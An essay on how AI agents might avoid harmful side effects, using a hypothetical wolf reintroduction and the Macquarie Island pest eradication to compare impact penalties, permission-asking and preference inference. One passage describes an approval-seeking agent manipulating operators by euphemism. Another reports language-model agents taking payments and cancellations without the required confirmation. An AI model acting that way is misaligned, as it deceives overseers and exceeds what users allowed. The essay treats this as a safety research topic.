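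The argument is about the inaction baseline, and a small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the rabbit population grew from 20,000 to 100,000 in the six years after the cats disappeared, and everything else would have been the same if the cats had stayed.

| Share of rabbits the cats would have eaten each year | Rabbits after six years with cats | Increase due to removing cats |
|---|---|---|
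| 5% | about 74,000 | about 26,000 |
| 10% | about 53,000 | about 47,000 |
| 20% | about 26,000 | about 74,000 |

A fairly modest disagreement about what cats ate is enough to make their removal the main cause rather than a minor one. Dowding and colleagues seem right that the virus mattered, but that doesn't excuse the cat eradication, because if the virus was going to fail, removing the other check on rabbits was riskier than it looked.

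Managers could decide what to do next without settling the dispute. Removing only the rabbits would have left the rats and mice, which also damaged the island and ate seabird eggs and chicks. The Australian and Tasmanian governments therefore paid about A$25 million for a single campaign against rabbits, rats and mice.

In the winter of 2010, bad weather stopped the helicopters after they had baited about 8% of the island. Even this partial baiting killed hundreds of native birds, many of them scavengers that had fed on poisoned carcasses. Before trying again, the managers released a second rabbit virus so that there would be fewer poisoned rabbits for scavengers to eat. They also sent out teams to collect carcasses.

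The second attempt, in 2011, covered the whole island. Hunters with dogs killed the 13 rabbits that survived it and kept searching until 2014, when the managers declared the island free of all three pests. The vegetation has recovered strongly, but the baiting killed more than 2,000 native birds.

Another unwanted effect was on brown skuas, large native seabirds that hunt and scavenge and had come to rely on rabbits for food. Travers and colleagues (2021), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, found that far fewer skuas bred on the island afterwards. The baiting had killed some, and the others had lost their prey. Whether this is damage again depends on the reference state, because the rabbits had probably been supporting more skuas than the island could feed without them.

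### The same safeguards in the valley

Three safeguards recur in these cases. Authorities exempt a change because it serves a purpose they have already adopted, they set separate limits on particular harms, and they require someone to monitor the results and respond.

The first two would make the valley's penalty work much better. Suppose the approved plan is to return wolves, and the penalty covers only elk numbers below 500, sheep losses above 25 a year, and any willow the agent itself flattens. The wolves take 100 sheep if there are no guard dogs, but dogs keep the losses under 25.

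| Plan | Elk | Sheep | Willow flattened | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful release, with dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful release, no dogs | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Careless release, with dogs | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shoot every elk | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The intended plan now incurs no penalty, so the designer can raise λ without making the agent abandon the task. In the earlier example, no value of λ produced the careful release. With these limits, the careful release keeps its full expected reward of 9, while the careless release earns 9.5 − 0.05λ, so the agent chooses the careful release at any λ above 10. Fencing the willow would also have zero deviation, so the reward has to be for the wolves and not just for the willow.

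Macquarie is a harder test. Removing the cats served a genuine conservation purpose, so an exemption based on purpose would have allowed it. A limit on bird deaths wouldn't have prevented the damage, which came from rabbits eating plants. Managers knew rabbits were a threat and had the virus to control them, but the control wasn't strong enough. Whoever writes a list of harms has to foresee each harm and also judge how well the remedy will work.

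Monitoring did detect the damage, but eleven years passed between the death of the last cat and the successful baiting. Managers responded to the 2010 bird deaths in less than a year, because the work came in stages, the helicopters had already stopped and there was a practical alternative. At the Oostvaardersplassen, people had also been watching the herds for years before the mass deaths of 2018 changed the policy.

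A duty to respond is therefore most useful before an effect can sustain itself. If the valley's wolves carried a parasite that reached the ranchers' dogs after eight years, pausing the agent would not stop the parasite from spreading. Whoever approved the release would have needed to test the wolves for parasites while they were still in the pen.

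## Can people tell the agent which changes are acceptable?

In the last example, whoever approved the plan set the limits on elk, sheep and flattened willow. An agent could also get such limits by asking people, or by inferring what they want from what they have already done. Either way, the line between intended change and damage would come from people rather than from a formula that doesn't include what they value.

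### Asking permission

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe an agent that knows it may change some features of its world, knows it must not change others, and is unsure about the rest. It treats every uncertain feature as forbidden until somebody says otherwise. Because people have little patience for questions, it chooses them as follows:

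1. It works out its best plan for each combination of answers that people might give.
2. It drops any question about a feature that none of those plans would change.
3. From the remaining questions, it picks the few that leave it with the smallest regret in the worst case.
4. It asks them, then follows the best plan that changes only permitted features.

Regret is how much more the agent could have achieved by asking different questions. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The robot never asks about a box in a far corner, because no answer would make it go that way.

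Suppose the agent in the invented valley knows it may bring in wolves and let the willow spread, but nobody has mentioned the elk, the sheep or the willow flats where it could build its pens. As before, a careful release earns 9 points and a careless one on the flats earns 9.5. Using guard dogs lowers the score by 2 points, and fencing the willow instead of releasing wolves earns only 2.

| Plan | What it needs permission to change | Value |
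|---|---|---|
| Fence the willow | Nothing | 2 |
| Careful release, with dogs | Elk | 7 |
| Careless release, with dogs | Elk, willow flats | 7.5 |
| Careful release, no dogs | Elk, sheep | 9 |
| Careless release, no dogs | Elk, willow flats, sheep | 9.5 |

If the agent may ask about two features, it compares three pairs:

| It asks about | Worst case: people would allow changes only to | Regret |
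|---|---|---|
| Elk and sheep | Elk and willow flats | 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 |
| Elk and willow flats | Elk and sheep | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| Sheep and willow flats | Elk and sheep | 9 − 2 = 7 |

So the agent asks people about elk and sheep. If they accept fewer elk but no loss of sheep, it makes a careful release and provides dogs, as the designer wanted, without anyone having to set λ. It doesn't ask about the flats because avoiding them loses only half a point, and without permission, it leaves them alone.

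This is a better result than any of the penalties achieved without hand-written limits, but it depends on assumptions that are more realistic for a building than for a valley. The agent must have a complete model of its world. It also counts a feature as changed whenever it differs from its starting value, so if a hard winter kills some sheep every few years, no plan, including doing nothing, leaves the flock unchanged. Permission to change elk numbers would also allow the agent to shoot the whole herd. Zhang and colleagues suggest allowing narrower or conditional permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, but the agent may then have to plan for far more combinations of answers.

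The 2018 method starts from a plan that the agent already knows is safe, such as the fence. If only wolves will work, the agent may have no such plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, describes an agent that asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

One of their examples fits the valley well. Suppose there are two possible release sites. One would disturb nesting eagles and the other would close a hiking trail, and either release would reduce the elk. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that people will accept fewer elk and a 60% chance that they will accept each of the other two effects. If the agent starts with an effect people are most likely to accept, it asks about a site first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the elk first takes only 1.7, because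 if people won't accept fewer elk, neither site can be used. The agent then reports that it can't do the task safely, which seems much better than quietly building a fence.

### Using the penalty as an alarm

Arbital's fallback is to list a plan's large effects in order of size and show them to the operators. For the valley, the list would begin with 20 more wolves (1.0) and 400 fewer elk (0.4), followed by the spread of willow and the loss of 100 sheep (0.2 each). Flattened willow (0.05) would come last. The operators could accept the changes in wolves and elk and the spread of willow, require guard dogs for the sheep, and tell the agent to move its pens.

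An alarm can still work despite mistakes that would ruin a penalty, because its list only has to include every change that people would consider large. If the designer divides the number of wolves by 1,000 instead of 20, the wolves drop to the bottom of the list, but an operator who reads that far can still approve them.

The size of a change is a poor guide to some ecological harms, though. A parasite that reached two of the ranchers' 40 dogs would also score 0.05, even though it could keep spreading for decades. The list for a real valley would be much longer than this one, and tired operators tend to approve whatever they are shown.

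The agent might also manipulate people into approving its side effects. Arbital warns that if people can exempt effects by approving them, the agent must not be built to prefer their approval, or it may look for effects that they would approve by mistake. For example, an agent rewarded only after approval might describe 400 missing elk as "a return to natural herd size". Having a separate program draw up the list would reduce this risk, provided that program had its own forecast of what the wolves would do.

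### Inferring wishes from the valley itself

People have often already shown what they want by how they keep a place. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* starts from the idea that a room full of unbroken vases is unlikely unless its owner takes care not to break them. The algorithm considers many possible sets of wishes and asks how likely each would be to produce the room as the robot finds it:

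**P(present state | wishes) = sum of P(history | wishes) over all histories that end in the present state**

The agent picks the wishes that make the present state most likely and adds them to the reward for its task. In the toy-train test that the impact penalties failed, this agent put the battery in, because a running train and a missing battery suggested that the owner, Alice, had been keeping the train going. It failed to protect a vase far from any route Alice would have taken, because it could infer nothing about her wishes from the vase's survival. When it was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more routes and protected the vase.

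In the valley, the algorithm would probably infer correctly that ranchers want the sheep alive, because a flock of 500 survives only through their work. But the valley has no wolves because people killed them, and the most likely explanation is that people wanted them gone, so the algorithm would wrongly infer that people want no wolves there.

That may well be true of the people who did it, but the people who now want wolves back are their great-grandchildren, and the algorithm treats them all as one person with one set of wishes. It might also infer that people disliked willow if willow disappeared while they were protecting their stock from wolves. It made a similar mistake in the battery test, where it also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because it couldn't distinguish that from wanting the train to run.

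It also learns nothing about things people value but never had to work for. The researchers give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, and a rare orchid that has survived in the valley without help would be another. They expect the inferred wishes to favour the status quo and to conflict with tasks that require change. They suggest that the robot might tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her what she wants. Restoration requires change, so an agent that did this would be back to asking permission.

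The original algorithm had to consider every possible history, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced an algorithm that instead learns to simulate backwards from the present, and it reproduced a skill in a simulated robot after seeing a single state. It still assumes that people arranged the present state to suit themselves, so a designer might do better to show the agent a neighbouring valley where wolves and ranchers already live side by side, because that state reflects the right wishes.

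### Counting what others can no longer do

Klassen and colleagues propose judging a plan by what it prevents others from doing afterwards. A *goal side effect* occurs when someone could reach a goal before the plan but not after it. A *policy side effect* occurs when their particular way of reaching it stops working, even if another way remains. The designer lists the goals in advance and gives each a weight, and a plan's score is the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach.

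In their example, a robot truck has to reach a factory, but it leaks oil on every square it touches, and wild animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan blocked all three of the animals' goals. A plan that changed as few facts about the world as possible made 13 unrequested changes instead of 17, but still blocked all three goals. A plan that minimized the number of blocked goals blocked only one, but took 38 seconds to compute instead of half a second.

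So in this test, counting changes did nothing for the animals, while counting lost goals helped two of the three possible journeys. Here is how the idea might apply to a wolf release:

| Who | Goal | Can they still reach it? | Does their usual way still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancher | Keep 500 sheep alive | Yes, by buying dogs | No |
| Hunter | Shoot one elk each autumn | Yes | Perhaps not, if elk leave the riverside |
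| Elk | Feed by the stream and survive | Many can't | No |
| Beaver | Dam the stream with willow | They couldn't before | They had none |

If the designer counts only lost goals, the rancher has suffered no side effect, because she can still protect the flock at her own expense. Counting lost methods gives the agent a reason to provide the dogs itself. Neither rule counts the beaver's gain, because both consider only goals that were achievable at the start.

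The designer decides whether the elk belong on the list. If they are included, every wolf release has a large side effect that no precaution can remove, and a high enough weight on the elk would make almost any other method look better. Leaving them out means their suffering has no effect on the score. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the listed goals may lead a robot to block unlisted ones.

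The table also assumes that the wolves hunt while everyone else pursues their goals. In the published version, the robot finishes its plan and then one other agent acts alone. If we applied that version literally, the wolves would stand still while the elk fed, so the release would have no side effects.

### Teaching language models what their tools do

These methods mostly date from 2018 to 2022 and come from small simulated worlds. More recent work deals with language models that act through software tools, for example to send an email or cancel an order. The practical question there is whether the model asks the user before acting when it should.

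In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool has a label showing whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients have read it. Each tool also has a "footprint", a list of what it reads and changes. The agent must propose any irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm it.

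An untrained model with four billion parameters took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on correct examples, it took none. But the habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over well to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. In 547 tasks there, the untrained model made only 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds, while the main trained versions made between 24 and 37. The researchers think the models had linked the habit to particular tool names. Writing the labels into the tool descriptions and renaming some tools during training reduced the number only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

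Larger models can also follow an instruction to confirm changes. In a follow-up to its main test, *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that a confirmation policy cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of users' goals they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Previewing each change reduced goal completion by less, but clearly helped only one of the models.

For a wolf release, a label would at least make the agent stop and ask before opening the pen. The footprint, meaning everything the tool affects, is harder to specify. A tool that moves a meeting affects only that meeting, but the footprint of a tool that releases wolves would have to include the elk, the willow, the sheep and the next valley, and whoever writes the label would need to know all this in advance.

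### What conservation software optimises

In conservation planning, the software only recommends actions, and people carry them out. CAPTAIN, one of the best-known systems based on reinforcement learning, recommends which sites to protect, and in what order, on a limited budget. According to *Beyond Expected Value*, it can substantially outperform Marxan, an older program for choosing sites. The 2026 version learns the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average, so planners can give more weight to the worst climate futures.

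That addresses the risk that a plan fails to protect biodiversity, not the risk that it harms something else. The paper's introduction describes the aim in terms of biodiversity outcomes and a budget, and mentions no separate term for side effects. If protecting a site closed a village's grazing land, the harm would affect such an objective only if it also raised the cost.

In a simpler case, *VORTEX* (2025) simulates anti-poaching patrols in a park with 400 areas and enough rangers to patrol 100 of them each week. The basic reward is 0.9 for a secure area and 0.1 for one at risk, whatever else the patrols do. A language model then adjusts the reward to match preferences that people express in words. The adjusted reward could account for side effects, but only those that somebody thinks to mention.

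*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie and Chapman, 2021) uses fishing quotas as one of its examples. The lack of a side-effect term is less alarming there than it would be in an agent that released animals by itself, because many people handle a quota before anyone catches a fish. But those people can object only to harms they notice.

### When people disagree

Zhang and colleagues' agent has one user, who decides whether to permit each change. A valley has ranchers, hunters, conservationists, a wildlife agency and people downstream. Suppose each of these five groups can veto any change, and each is 80% likely to accept a given change, with every decision independent. The chance that all five accept a reduction in elk is then 33%, and the chance that they all accept three changes, to elk, sheep and the willow flats, is 3.5%.

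This is another reason to ask few questions and to choose plans that need few permissions. It also makes a simple veto look unworkable, since the valley would probably stay as it is and the groups that want it restored would always lose. But a majority vote would let four groups approve the loss of the fifth group's livelihood. In practice people bargain, and ranchers might accept wolves if somebody pays for guard dogs and for the sheep that wolves kill. An agent that asks about elk and sheep separately would never discover this.

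People don't always agree even on when an agent should ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators reviewed 13 office requests that the designers considered ambiguous, and they agreed that the agent needed to ask first for only 10. The requests were about emails and meetings, where the stakes are low and everyone understands the options.

### Releasing the wolves in stages

People can't give informed permission for an effect that nobody has foreseen. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that don't know about their side effects, such as a robot that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this matters. It proposes letting the robot learn from the user's feedback and changing the surroundings. Feedback comes only after some damage, so the first mistake needs to be small. Ranchers in the valley could change the surroundings even before the first release, by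 moving their sheep away from the pens.

A staged release is meant to let people approve a small change at a time, such as a fall in elk numbers to 900, and revise their answers as they learn more. The agent might release five wolves, report what happened, and need new permission to release five more. The managers of Macquarie Island accidentally got a similar chance to reconsider after the partial baiting of 2010.

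Zhang and colleagues' idea of a "revertible" feature would be useful here. In their building, a robot may be allowed to open a door as long as it closes it before finishing. An agent could similarly ask to release wolves as long as it could still recapture them.

But wolves breed, and if five wolves increase by 30% a year, there will be more than 20 after six years without any further release. Suppose that people decide to wait eight years before the second stage, in case a slow parasite reaches the ranchers' dogs. By then the valley has about 41 wolves, twice as many as the whole plan called for, so the decision about the second stage hardly matters.

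Releasing only males at first would prevent this. People could learn whether the wolves killed sheep and whether they carried parasites while it was still possible to catch them all. They would learn much less about the willow, because a few males that never formed a breeding pack might barely affect the elk. Early stages are therefore better for detecting direct harms than for testing the cascade.

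Reviewers also need to know what they could do if a change goes wrong. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asks people to compare how two agents repaired damage on a computer, and instructs them to consider any new harm the repair caused, such as disruption or downtime. Repairing a failed wolf release can also cause new harm. Trapping five collared wolves is a small intervention, but poisoning a pack that has spread over two valleys would also kill foxes and eagles.
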